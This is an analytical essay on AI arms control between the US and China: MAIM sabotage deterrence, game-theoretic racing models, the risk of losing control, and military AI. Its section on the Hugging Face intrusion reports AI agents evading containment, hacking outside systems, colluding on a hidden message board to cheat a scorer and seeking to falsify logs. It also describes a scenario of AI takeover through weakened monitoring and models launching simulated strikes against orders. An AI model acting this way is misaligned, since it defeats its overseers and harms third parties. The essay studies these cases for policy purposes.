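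Unlike rivals in ordinary trade or espionage, rivals who think one of them is about to win permanently do not expect many more rounds. In this example, cooperation would collapse if both governments came to believe the contest had a 60 per cent chance of ending in the next round. MAIM is meant to keep the contest going by stopping anyone from winning it, so its success depends partly on governments already believing that it will succeed. The nuclear rivalry had less of this problem, because retaliation did not become less destructive when leaders lost faith in deterrence.

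### Whether a data centre is more like a city or a silo

The two camps also disagree about whether data centres should be protected, and both cite the Cold War. Hendrycks and his co-authors treat a data centre rather like a city under the ABM Treaty, which a country leaves exposed to show that it is not preparing to dominate. Mazarr treats it more like a retaliatory force, which makes a crisis safer if it can survive an attack. In his view, MAD kept the peace because neither side could carry out a successful first strike, so a doctrine that plans for first strikes reverses its logic. He and his co-authors had already warned in 2025 of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

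Mazarr proposes nearly the reverse of MAIM. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would meanwhile disperse, hide and harden its own projects, improve its intelligence on Chinese AI, keep up with Chinese progress, and prepare its society for accidents and attacks. He concedes that the two governments trust each other too little for promises alone to work. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, RAND, April 2026) also favours resilience. Its aim is for the United States to be able to withstand a rival's advances in AI, rather than to win the race or slow it.

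A data centre about to produce superintelligence would be more like a silo containing a missile with MIRVs than a city or a submarine, because it would both threaten the rival and be exposed to attack. It would therefore give the rival a motive and an opportunity to strike first. Mazarr would take away the opportunity, while MAIM is supposed to discourage anyone from building a project that provides the motive.

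The choice between them depends largely on how fast AI advances. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields, with no single moment at which a rival could be disarmed. In that case, better-protected data centres should cause little alarm. But if Hendrycks and his co-authors are right, a rival could see the construction of hardened sites as the last warning before a bid for dominance, and might attack before the work was finished. Delaney therefore recommends that supporters of MAIM favour remote data centres with less than the highest level of cybersecurity, and that supporters of an American race favour hardened ones and a firm promise to retaliate.

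A defender of MAIM, in a reply to Wildeford and Delaney's article, suggested that stealing a rival's model could count as a milder kind of sabotage, because it narrows the gap without destroying anything. Wildeford and Delaney had argued that China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. A country that can copy the leader's model has much less need to bomb the leader's project. But theft also spreads dangerous models, and it gives the leader a reason to improve its security, a step MAIM would discourage.

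### Sharing the off-switch

A multi-sovereign version of MAIM would replace many of these threats with an international organisation, which would gather most of the computing power used for advanced AI into a few secure facilities and coordinate development there. The organisation and every participating state could monitor the work and halt it. They would first limit access to computing and models, then use collective off-switches, and intervene unilaterally only in extreme cases. France, Britain and other countries that are not leading in AI could start the arrangement as an open coalition and announce in advance roughly what would make them intervene.

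This version responds to several weaknesses in the original. States could see what the facilities were computing, and using a switch would not kill anyone or start a fire. It also allows for improvements in algorithms. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, and improvements to finished models triple efficiency again, the same chips achieve about nine times as much a year later. Satellite counts of chips would then become a steadily worse guide to what a country could do with them, so the organisation would have to inspect the facilities from inside.

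Giving many states the power to halt development makes mistaken halts more likely. If ten states each had a 2 per cent chance of stopping the work by mistake in a given year, the chance that at least one did so would be about 18 per cent. A mistaken halt is much better than a mistaken missile strike, but frequent halts would give the leading states a reason to leave. The larger difficulty is getting them to join, and the multi-sovereign plan is less convincing on this than on what a treaty might contain. The United States would have to place its most valuable computers where China and others could switch them off, while believing it was ahead. Pressure from a coalition of middle powers might help a little, but those powers can make few threats that Washington or Beijing would fear.

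### A preventive threat and the treaty it might support

MAIM does not create mutual vulnerability in the sense of 1972, because each side mainly threatens the other's AI project, and the threat may become worthless if the other side finishes first. It is a threat of preventive attack, since a state would have to act before being attacked, based on a judgement about the future. Hendrycks and Khoja call this self-defence, which may justify it morally but does not make it easier to decide when to attack.

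This view could still help produce limits. If American and Chinese leaders believed that sabotage would spoil any lead they gained by racing, they might accept a pause in AI for much the same reason that Laird accepted one in missile defence. They would not have to think the situation fair or permanent. The belief might even be roughly true as long as advanced AI needs huge, exposed data centres.

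Suspected cheating would be more dangerous under a treaty resting on MAIM than under the ABM Treaty. A country that lost confidence in the ABM Treaty could give six months' notice and build defences or more missiles, but under a treaty resting on MAIM it might have to attack within weeks. Such a treaty would therefore need to limit things that governments can check early and count with some confidence, as the ABM Treaty did. Governments could not check a ban on intelligence recursion this way, because a data centre looks the same from above whether people or machines are directing the research.

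Abecassis recommends drawing the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Rivals would then have months or years to argue over a violation before anyone had to consider sabotage. Countries would give up a lot under these limits, because the same chips run useful and harmless services, and the limits are meant to prevent advanced AI development altogether. A leading country confident of winning would refuse them unless it feared sabotage more than it valued its lead, or feared the technology itself.

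## The view that loss of control endangers both sides alike

Loss of control means an AI system acting against its developers' intentions in ways they cannot stop. If this could happen with any superintelligence, the United States and China are already vulnerable to each other's projects and to their own. Some writers think this shared danger could give both governments a reason for restraint, as the threat of retaliation did with nuclear weapons, because a government gains nothing by being the first to build a system it cannot control.

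### How the case for racing can defeat itself

The case for an AI race assumes that the winner would gain a decisive advantage over nuclear-armed rivals, and that governments are rational, well informed and concerned above all with their own survival. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) do not defend either assumption, but they argue that anyone who accepts both should expect a race to bring war, loss of control or the end of democracy at home.

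War could come because a rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has a reason to attack the project before it is finished, as in the sabotage that MAIM threatens. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid this. First, China might not understand what superintelligence means, but then it would not be racing and the United States would have no reason to race. Second, the United States might hide its project, which is very hard when the project needs enormous data centres. Third, China might hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that neither side would have time for safety. This reasoning is sound for governments that share the racers' beliefs, though Mazarr found little sign of those beliefs in Washington or Beijing.

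Katzke and Futerman argue that a decisive advantage makes loss of control both more dangerous and more likely. A system able to overwhelm every army could also overwhelm the country that built it. The very fast progress that a decisive advantage requires leaves developers little time to learn whether methods that controlled one system will control a much stronger one. A race also tempts them to move people from that work to improving capabilities.

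The point about severity is hard to dispute, because it follows almost directly from the definition of a decisive advantage. The point about likelihood shows only that the risk is higher than it would otherwise be. Doubling a chance of one in a thousand, for example, still leaves it at one in five hundred. Katzke and Futerman say they take no position on how likely loss of control is, but when they sum up they call the probability high without having shown that it is.

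Even a superintelligence that stayed under control could end democracy in the country that built it, because the few people who controlled it could use it to seize power. This should worry Americans who want to race in order to defend democracy. This danger is a weaker basis for an agreement with China, whose leaders have no democracy to protect, although they might well fear whoever ran the project. Leaders in either country might also expect to control the superintelligence themselves.

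An example in the same paper shows why a frightened government might race anyway. Suppose the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. Suppose it also considers a Chinese superintelligence equally bad whether or not China controls it. A government concerned with its own survival would build, and accept a 10 per cent risk to everyone. An agreement would change its mind only if it brought the chance of a Chinese project below 10 per cent.

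Katzke and Futerman conclude that the United States and China face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers that both hold back but would race if it expected the other to. CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* quotes Alex Capri of the National University of Singapore, who instead calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would race whatever the other did. Reassurance would be enough to sustain a treaty in a trust dilemma, but not in a prisoner's dilemma, where each government has a reason to cheat even when it is sure the other would comply.

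### What a small chance of catastrophe does to the racing model

The racing model can show when each description fits. In its equal-stakes case, the leader expects +40 from racing and 0 from restraint. Let *c* be the chance that the race ends in a catastrophe that costs each side *D*. Racing is now worth

(1 − *c*)(*wV* − (1 − *w*)*L*) − *cD*.

If *D* is 1,000, which is ten times the harm from losing, the leader's expected payoff is 40 − 1,040*c*, so the leader prefers restraint once *c* exceeds about 3.8 per cent. The follower already preferred restraint, so the risk of catastrophe changes only the leader's choice.

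Agreement therefore depends on what the leader believes *c* to be, and a small difference in that estimate can reverse the decision. An official who puts the risk at 2 per cent should advise racing, while one who puts it at 5 per cent should advise restraint, and no experiment could establish in advance which of them was right. The decision also depends on how severe a catastrophe the leader expects. If it expects nothing worse than a serious accident, with *D* at 50, it races until *c* reaches 44 per cent.

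The 3.8 per cent figure also depends on an agreement removing the danger completely. If slower development still carried a 3 per cent chance of catastrophe, the leader would race as long as *c* was below about 6.7 per cent.

A country that prefers a mutual halt to a mutual race can still be tempted to cheat. The table gives the leader's expected values, assuming that a country racing alone is certain to win and that the risk is the same whoever builds the system.

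| Chance of catastrophe | Both hold back | Both race | Leader races alone | Leader holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | +19 | +78 | −118 |
| 5% | 0 | −12 | +45 | −145 |
| 10% | 0 | −64 | −10 | −190 |
| 20% | 0 | −168 | −120 | −280 |

If *c* is 5 per cent, Capri is right. The leader would prefer an agreement to a race, but it would do best by racing while the other side held back. Katzke and Futerman are right only if *c* is above about 9 per cent, because then even racing alone is worse for the leader than mutual restraint.

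They also claim that verification could be far from perfect, but this depends heavily on the payoffs. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, their argument requires that it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should then hold back if it sees more than an 11 per cent chance that its rival will. In the table's 10 per cent row, the leader would need to be about 93 per cent sure that its rival will hold back, because holding back alone is so much worse than joining the race. In the 20 per cent row, it would need to be only about 48 per cent sure. Governments therefore need less verification as their fear of the technology grows relative to their fear of each other.

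### Whether either side would break an agreement

A country that cheats may not race alone for long, because its rival may find out and start racing too. Aarne and Petrie (2025) include this in a similar model, in which a state that detects cheating abandons the agreement at once, so the cheat gains only a head start. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, their paper, proposes adding a secure processor to AI chips that could prove to foreign governments what a chip had computed, or refuse to run forbidden work.

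They give an agreement that both sides keep a value of 1, and give both defeat and catastrophe a value of 0. The agreement is stable if

value of winning × chance of avoiding catastrophe × cheat's chance of winning < 1.

Aarne and Petrie think it reasonable to value winning at no more than 1.5 and to put the chance of catastrophe in an uncontrolled race at 10 per cent or more. They base the 10 per cent partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, in which the median researcher saw at least a 5 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They argue that the risk would be higher in a race without coordination. With these values, a side gains by cheating only if a head start gives it at least a 74 per cent chance of winning.

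The result is sensitive to the value of winning. If winning is worth 2, the limit falls to about 56 per cent, so even a short head start could be tempting. A one-in-three chance of catastrophe would bring the limit back to 75 per cent. If winning is worth 1.5, the same one-in-three chance would deter even a cheat that was sure to win. (The paper's appendix misprints the formula for this last threshold.)

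An agreement is harder to reach when one side is already far ahead. At Aarne and Petrie's central values, a leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning would not join, because racing is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 1.08, to it, compared with 1 for an agreement. It would join if it put the chance of catastrophe above about 17 per cent, or if the follower offered concessions, as Aarne and Petrie suggest. In the racing model, a large lead also makes an agreement harder to keep. At a 5 per cent risk, the leader would cheat if a head start raised its chance of winning from 70 to more than 76 per cent, so inspectors would have to detect cheating very quickly.

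Aarne and Petrie admit that governments would probably rather lose to other people than to an uncontrolled AI, which makes cheating more attractive than their model implies. They also expect an agreement based on verification to be more stable than one that chips enforce automatically. If a country secretly learned to defeat automatic enforcement, it could build a lead while its rival's chips were still restricted. Under verification alone, the rival could respond immediately, although both might then rush into the work they had banned.

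### How the danger differs from retaliation

Officials in 1972 knew that a thermonuclear warhead would destroy a city, but nobody knows whether a superintelligence would escape control. The case for limits can survive that uncertainty, since a chance of a few per cent is enough to justify them when the harm is very large. Disagreement among experts weakens that case more. Nuclear tests had shown what the weapons did, and both governments could study how many of them would survive a first strike. A government that wants to race in AI can find respected scientists who consider loss of control very unlikely, and its rival cannot prove them wrong.

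A country's own AI could also endanger it. This strengthens the case for limits, because a threat of retaliation works only if the other side believes it, while an uncontrolled AI could do harm without anyone deciding to carry out a threat. Each country therefore also has a direct interest in the safety of the other's project. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, speaking to CBS News, proposed "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces the risks for its own security, regardless of what the other does. But a country has less need for a treaty if it can protect itself better alone.

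Neither country can inflict loss of control on the other as punishment for cheating, so a country that breaks an AI agreement may get away with it. Nor does anyone have a reason to preserve the danger. Both superpowers spent heavily to maintain their ability to retaliate, whereas AI safety researchers are trying to make loss of control less likely. If they reduced *c* from 10 to 3 per cent, the leader in the model would go back to racing. Safety research could therefore weaken the case for limits well before it made AI safe. But neither side would feel threatened by the other's progress in controlling AI, so they could share it more easily than they could have shared missile defences.

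Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, points out another difference. A handful of states hold nuclear arsenals, in known places and under chains of command, but most AI risk is not confined in this way. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would therefore cover only part of the danger. This objection applies less to limits on the most advanced projects, because those need data centres that few organisations can afford.

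The most serious problem with this view is that a careful developer might avoid the catastrophe. Neither superpower could escape retaliation by launching its missiles more carefully, but a government may believe that its own engineers would keep control of a superintelligence and its rival's would not. Suppose each government puts the risk at 2 per cent for its own project and 10 per cent for the other's. By the figures in the table, each expects +78 from racing alone and −190 from holding back alone. They are back in a prisoner's dilemma even though both fear the technology, and fear of a reckless rival can become a reason to finish first.

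### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 a limited loss of control tested these beliefs. OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could break into software, using weaker safeguards than it applies to its products. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how AI agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. The agents then broke into part of OpenAI's own research network and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, where they obtained limited private data. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's monitoring did not raise the alarm until 19 July, eight days after the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers.

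Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. They published their findings in August as Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Greenblatt (2026) reports in a summary with the same title that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Within hours, the agents had found a general way to cheat on the test. In their recorded reasoning, the most common purpose of the attack was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that it would accept the stolen answers, though OpenAI's scorer would have accepted them anyway.

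The agents also looked for ways to falsify records of their actions, but the investigators rarely found signs that the agents meant to deceive people. OpenAI traced the behaviour partly to training that had rewarded cheating and partly to tasks that seemed impossible. Its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board.

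The outside investigation was narrow. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked for an examination of events between 7 and 13 July only, although the behaviour had begun in May. The investigators also did not assess OpenAI's safeguards.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, gave the most alarming interpretation, which was her personal opinion. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), she wrote that, compared with cheating by AI models six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She thinks that within six months agents could probably maintain a hidden operation inside an AI company. They might then recruit newer models, weaken the monitoring and gradually take over the company as it handed them more of its work. By then, governments and armed forces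 might depend on the same systems.

Sceptics reply that the incident is not evidence of a danger on that scale. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, blames the company for neglecting basic engineering that could have prevented the intrusion. In AI Now Institute's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test*, she argues that talk of autonomous machines excuses OpenAI while advertising its products. In *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue?*, Newport attributes the agents' choice of attack to the unpredictability of language models, not to a "rogue intelligence". OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* gives the sceptics some support, claiming that the safeguards on the company's products would have detected the intrusion.

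The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) compares the intrusion to the Morris worm. In 1988 a graduate student released a program meant to measure the internet, but a mistake in his code caused it to disable about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the network. In response, the United States set up an emergency team that became a model for others. The commentary recommends building a similar capacity to respond to AI agents, and warns that banning whole categories of experiment could hold back progress without making anyone safer.

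The sceptics are right about the scale of the harm. An intrusion that took limited data, and that OpenAI could still halt by stopping its tests, is little evidence about whether an AI could defeat an army. Cotra's conclusion depends on forecasts about later models. But bad engineering is not very reassuring, because *c* depends on the precautions companies take when they are in a hurry. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings. This was not the only case. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results.

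The incident should make a leading developer less confident that it would quickly notice a loss of control. Khlaaf's explanation could instead reassure a rival government. If ordinary care would have prevented the intrusion, that government may decide that its own engineers would have taken that care.

### A slower pace and a larger lead

In September 2026 Amodei, of Anthropic, asked for both restraint and a lead over China. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve AI so that work on preventing the risks can keep up, partly because AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer. The blogger Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, summarises the plan in three stages: independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and eventually some international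 coordination that includes China.

But Amodei, quoted by CBS News, also wants the United States and its partners "to keep democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible" because it would give them breathing room. This is coherent if, as Aschenbrenner argued, a long lead leaves time for safety checks, which would make the leader's *c* lower than in a close race. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) objects that if AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh manufacturing, alliances and everything else, nobody should assume that the United States would still control it. Katzke and Futerman make a similar argument against racing.

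In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) adds that Anthropic is winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and questions whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. A leading company might want a slowdown because it fears a catastrophe or because it would protect its lead. Its call for restraint is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous it thinks AI is. Accepting limits that reduced its own lead would be stronger evidence.

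China's foreign ministry dismissed such "narratives of threat", but in the racing model a follower might have reason to reject the offer even if it shared Amodei's fears. At a 10 per cent risk, the follower's expected payoff is −136 from racing and −190 from holding back while the leader continues. Amodei does not ask China to stop alone, but a plan designed to keep the American lead as large as possible could look like that to Beijing. A slowdown that bound both countries would be worth 0 to China, much better than either of those outcomes, even if the existing gap remained.

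## The view that military AI gives only partial advantages, so limits need no mutual vulnerability

A fourth view is that AI will change armed forces roughly as radio and radar did. The first country to use it well would gain real advantages, but only in some kinds of fighting and only until others caught up. States once bargained over battleships and poison gas, even though neither weapon let one great power destroy another within hours. If this fourth view is right, they could bargain over particular uses of AI in the same way.

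### Why being first might not be enough

Supporters of a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of mental work, assume that the first country to control it could dominate all the others. In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt this assumption, which seems to require a capability level N at which a country could defeat any rival with weaker AI, even AI at level N − 1. They find it at least as plausible that dominance takes a large gap, such as level 30 against level 15. Very advanced AI might then overpower a country with only today's models but fail against a rival one level behind.

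They also give reasons why a large gap may never open. Adding computing power and data may bring diminishing returns, which would make it harder to push ahead than to catch up. Followers can train their own models on the answers of the leader's model (distillation) or steal the model itself. On a five-level scale of security, most experts place AI companies at level 2 or 3, and only level 5 would keep out a determined, well-funded state. Military strength also depends heavily on numbers. A country whose AI designs better drones still has to build them, and robotics has advanced slowly compared with software.

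Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum summarise their case in a table of payoffs, of which only the order matters.

| What a country does | Payoff if its rival holds back | Payoff if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Holds back | 3 | 0 |
| Races, as supporters of racing see it | 4 | 2 |
| Races, after the two philosophers' corrections | 3 | 1 |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the 2 to 1 because racing increases the risk of catastrophe, and the 4 to 3 because a decisive lead is less likely than racers think. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is true of strict dominance, since racing and holding back now have the same payoff against a peaceful rival. But racing is still never worse, and it is better if the rival races, so a government that is unsure of its rival should still race. Doubts about a decisive lead are not enough to change its choice. The argument therefore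 also depends on the inspections and penalties they propose later, which would reduce the payoff from racing.

### Slow adoption, and why armed forces may be an exception

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes a broader case for gradual change. They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did. Narayanan's slide presentation of the same name, based on the essay, separates the invention of a method from the products built on it, their first users, and the slow adaptation of everything else. A company can invent a better model in months, but a hospital may take years to reorganise its work around it. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to take over AI research gradually, with no single moment of takeoff.

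A critical reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. The objection is fair, because both sides would expect a slow start. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is also of limited use for arms control, since they explicitly leave out military AI.

In *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology*, Sullivan (2026), who teaches law at the US Military Academy, argues that armed forces may adopt AI faster than civilian institutions because the usual checks on new technology are weak in war. A hospital that adopts a bad system faces lawsuits, while taxpayers, soldiers and foreign civilians bear most of the harm from a bad military one, and secrecy hides many of the failures. In its AI strategy, the Pentagon calls adoption a race in which "speed wins" and threatens the funding of exercises that make too little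 use of AI. In 2025 it signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four competing AI companies. On 27 February 2026 it labelled one of them, Anthropic, a national security risk for restricting how the armed forces could use its models. Less than 24 hours later, the armed forces reportedly used Anthropic's Claude as they began operations in Iran.

Paul Scharre, who has written widely on autonomous weapons, said in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez that AI takes up only about 1 per cent of the US defence budget. He also said the United States and China are in an "adoption competition" over whose armed forces can learn to use it. The small budget share is compatible with Sullivan's account, because an organisation can adopt software quickly without spending much of its budget on it.

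The view that military AI gives only partial advantages can hold even if armies adopt AI quickly, because if every major army does so, none stays far ahead for long. The view depends on how fast followers adopt it compared with leaders, which researchers have partly measured.

### How quickly followers catch up

Most of the measurements compare closed models, which companies keep on their own computers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best closed models are American and the best open ones are mostly Chinese, so the gap between them is a rough guide to the gap between the two countries. Epoch AI measured this gap on its general capabilities index. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and says the American lead over China tends to be about as long as the lag it found.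 *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings, includes a later measurement of the same skill.

| Source, 2026 | What it compared | Follower's lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | Open and closed models, general ability | 4 months |
| CAISI, May | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, general ability | 8 months |
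| AISI, July | Open and closed models, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October | Open and closed models, hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The choice of test explains some of the difference between four months and eight. DeepSeek reported that its model matched American models that were only two months old. CAISI included tests whose questions were not public and found the model closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. *How far behind are open models* finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, perhaps because developers can prepare for them. It also warns that testing can overstate the gap, since testers often run open models through outside services that may make them perform worse.

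A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. On CAISI's scale, the odds of solving a task triple with every 200 points, and GPT-5.5 scored 460 points more than DeepSeek V4. On a task that DeepSeek V4 had an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time. Hacking matters more to armed forces than most of what these tests cover. CAISI found that another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, was significantly weaker at hacking than the best closed American models, although it was probably the strongest open model when it came out.

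It is unclear whether the gap is closing. AISI's newer figure is shorter than the lag of 6 to 10 months it had measured in hacking for open models released between January and September 2025. But Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag was slightly longer in 2026 than in October 2025, when it was about three months. When the Chinese company Moonshot introduced Kimi K3 in July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in one popular comparison of text models and suggested that the American lead might have collapsed. Epoch's October figure gives little support to this, at least in hacking.

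These results fit the view that leads are short, but they cover only models that companies have released. A leading laboratory can use a better model privately for months before its rivals see it. A short lead may also be enough if progress is fast, as in the earlier example of two countries six months apart. AISI warns that its figures do not predict how soon open models will match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026 that showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen.

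Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer the objection about speed much as Katzke and Futerman would. They point out that very rapid progress makes a loss of control more likely, and that a country without control of its AI has no decisive advantage. That risk reduces the expected value of a short lead, but it does not show that the lead would be too short to be decisive.

In ordinary military work, though, a lead of four to eight months seems too short to give much advantage. If an army takes two years to buy, test and learn to use a system, its rival will often have an equally good model by the time the system is in use. In hacking, however, a better model can be useful on the day it is ready.

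### What three uses of military AI leave exposed

Even if neither side can win outright, each may be able to hurt the other. Three properties of nuclear retaliation mattered for stability: both sides were exposed to it, a first strike could not remove that exposure, and neither side could escape it by other means. Uses of military AI have these properties to different degrees.

| Use of AI | Are both sides exposed? | Does the exposure survive a first blow? | Could one side escape? |
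|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Yes, mainly on the battlefield | Mostly | For short periods |
| Decision support and targeting | Only if both have good systems | Doubtful | Partly, by hiding and deception |
| Cyber operations against infrastructure | Yes, to an uncertain degree | Mostly | Partly, by repairing software faster |

Autonomous weapons choose or follow targets without a person steering them. In Ukraine, both armies rely on drones, and radio jamming has encouraged both to build drones that are controlled through a fibre-optic cable or guided by software for the last part of the flight. Sullivan describes "Test in Ukraine", a programme run by the government-backed organisation Brave1, in which foreign companies try out weapons in combat and receive performance data almost at once. Neither army can eliminate the other's drones in a single attack, because small workshops and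 scattered units can keep making and launching them. A new jammer or interceptor reduces the threat to one side until the other adapts.

So autonomous weapons pass the second and third tests fairly well, but they do too little harm. McNamara's standard for retaliation was the destruction of a society, and drones on the present scale fall far short of that. Russia and Ukraine have been exposed to each other's drones for years, yet they have neither stopped fighting nor agreed to limit drones. A government that can tolerate this exposure has reason to want better weapons and defences, but little reason to want a treaty.

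Decision-support systems sort intelligence, suggest targets and recommend actions. According to Sullivan, Israel's armed forces used to identify about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and AI tools including Lavender and Habsora ("the Gospel") raised this to 100 a day. Sustained for a year, that pace would be a more than 700-fold increase. But nobody outside the Israeli forces knows how many of the targets were correct. Human analysts also misidentify targets, and military researchers attributed about half of the incidents of civilian harm between 2007 and 2012 to misidentification.

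The Gaza case was also one-sided, since Hamas had nothing comparable. The United States and China would both have such systems, which in one respect would make a crisis more dangerous. The systems depend on satellites, sensors, communication links and computers, and a side that lost these early would have to choose targets from old information. So each side would have some reason to attack the other's networks first and to fire before its own target list went out of date. Decoys and frequent movement offer some protection, but a commander who doubts they will work has another reason to act early.

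Both sides do share the risk of bad advice from AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which five language models played the leaders of countries in simulated crises. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and a few runs ended in nuclear use. In a later study of twelve newer models, some launched simulated nuclear strikes against orders. These experiments are weak evidence about present systems, because developers have since replaced most of the models and the experiments gave them a leader's job, whereas armed forces mostly use AI to inform people. But such an error could start a war that neither government wanted, so each has an interest in the quality of the other's software.

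Cyber operations against power, water or communications come closest to mutual vulnerability. Both countries depend on networks with many flaws, and Scharre expects AI to spread fastest in this kind of warfare because it happens where AI already works. In one of AISI's tests, a model must complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as the best closed model of seven months earlier. It kept pace with a newer American model up to step 11 and then stalled. No one was defending the simulated network, so the test is easier than a real attack.

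A first cyberattack would not disarm the victim, because its hackers and copies of its models would survive elsewhere. It might still lose some means of retaliation, since an intruder loses a way into a network once the defender finds it. A country with the best models can also partly escape vulnerability by using them to find and repair its own flaws before others can exploit them. AISI's figures suggest that it has four to seven months to do so. But repairs show attackers where the flaws were. In a result from late October 2026, Epoch AI used the open model GLM-5.3 to turn published repairs for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, before users had received the repairs, at about $1,000 each.

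Nobody knows whether the harm would be bad enough to deter a great power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that states with strong hacking forces have carried out few very damaging cyberattacks, even during wars. AI may change this, but for now a government could reasonably doubt both its rivals' threats and its own.

### Treaties that rested on cost, stigma and fear of a reply

If military AI makes states only partly vulnerable to each other, limits on it need a basis other than mutual vulnerability. Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth studied earlier attempts to restrict weapons in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022). They argued that states weigh a weapon's military value against how horrible it seems, and that restraint also has to be practical, meaning states can define it clearly and check that others observe it. Five agreements show how these conditions combine.

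The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 rested mainly on cost and an agreed ratio. It allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons each of battleships and similar vessels, and Japan 315,000. Japan was then spending nearly a third of its government's budget on its navy, and the US Congress was reluctant to pay for the fleet American admirals wanted.

In the racing model, lower stakes lead the leader to prefer limits only if racing itself has a cost. A leader with a 70 per cent chance of winning expects +40 from racing when both stakes are 100 and +8 when both are 20, so it races in either case. If racing also costs each side 10, whoever wins, the leader still expects +30 at stakes of 100. At stakes of 20, it expects −2 and the follower −18, so both prefer limits. The leader would then accept limits even with a risk of just under 10 per cent that its rival would secretly break the agreement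 and win.

On this view, military AI has smaller stakes than nuclear weapons, but it lacks the heavy cost of battleships. One per cent of a defence budget is a small expense, and private companies that hope for profit pay for most of the underlying research. Battleships also took years to build in dockyards that foreigners could watch, while an army can update the software in its drones overnight. A ratio of advanced chips could replace the ratio of tonnage, but better algorithms would soon change what each chip could do. Even the naval ratio pushed competition into cruisers, which had no overall tonnage limit until 1930. Japan gave notice of its withdrawal in 1934, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

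The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature a few weeks before Nixon and Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty, rested on the low military value of biological weapons and on disgust at them. Such weapons are slow, unpredictable and liable to infect the side that uses them. Nixon had already given up American biological weapons in 1969, partly because nuclear weapons could deter a biological attack, so the threat of nuclear retaliation helped to make the convention acceptable even though the text does not mention it. The convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly violated it with a very large weapons programme, which Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992. The United States could survive this cheating because the programme did not upset the balance of power. Few generals consider AI useless, so low military value might support a ban on some especially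 unreliable application but not on military AI in general.

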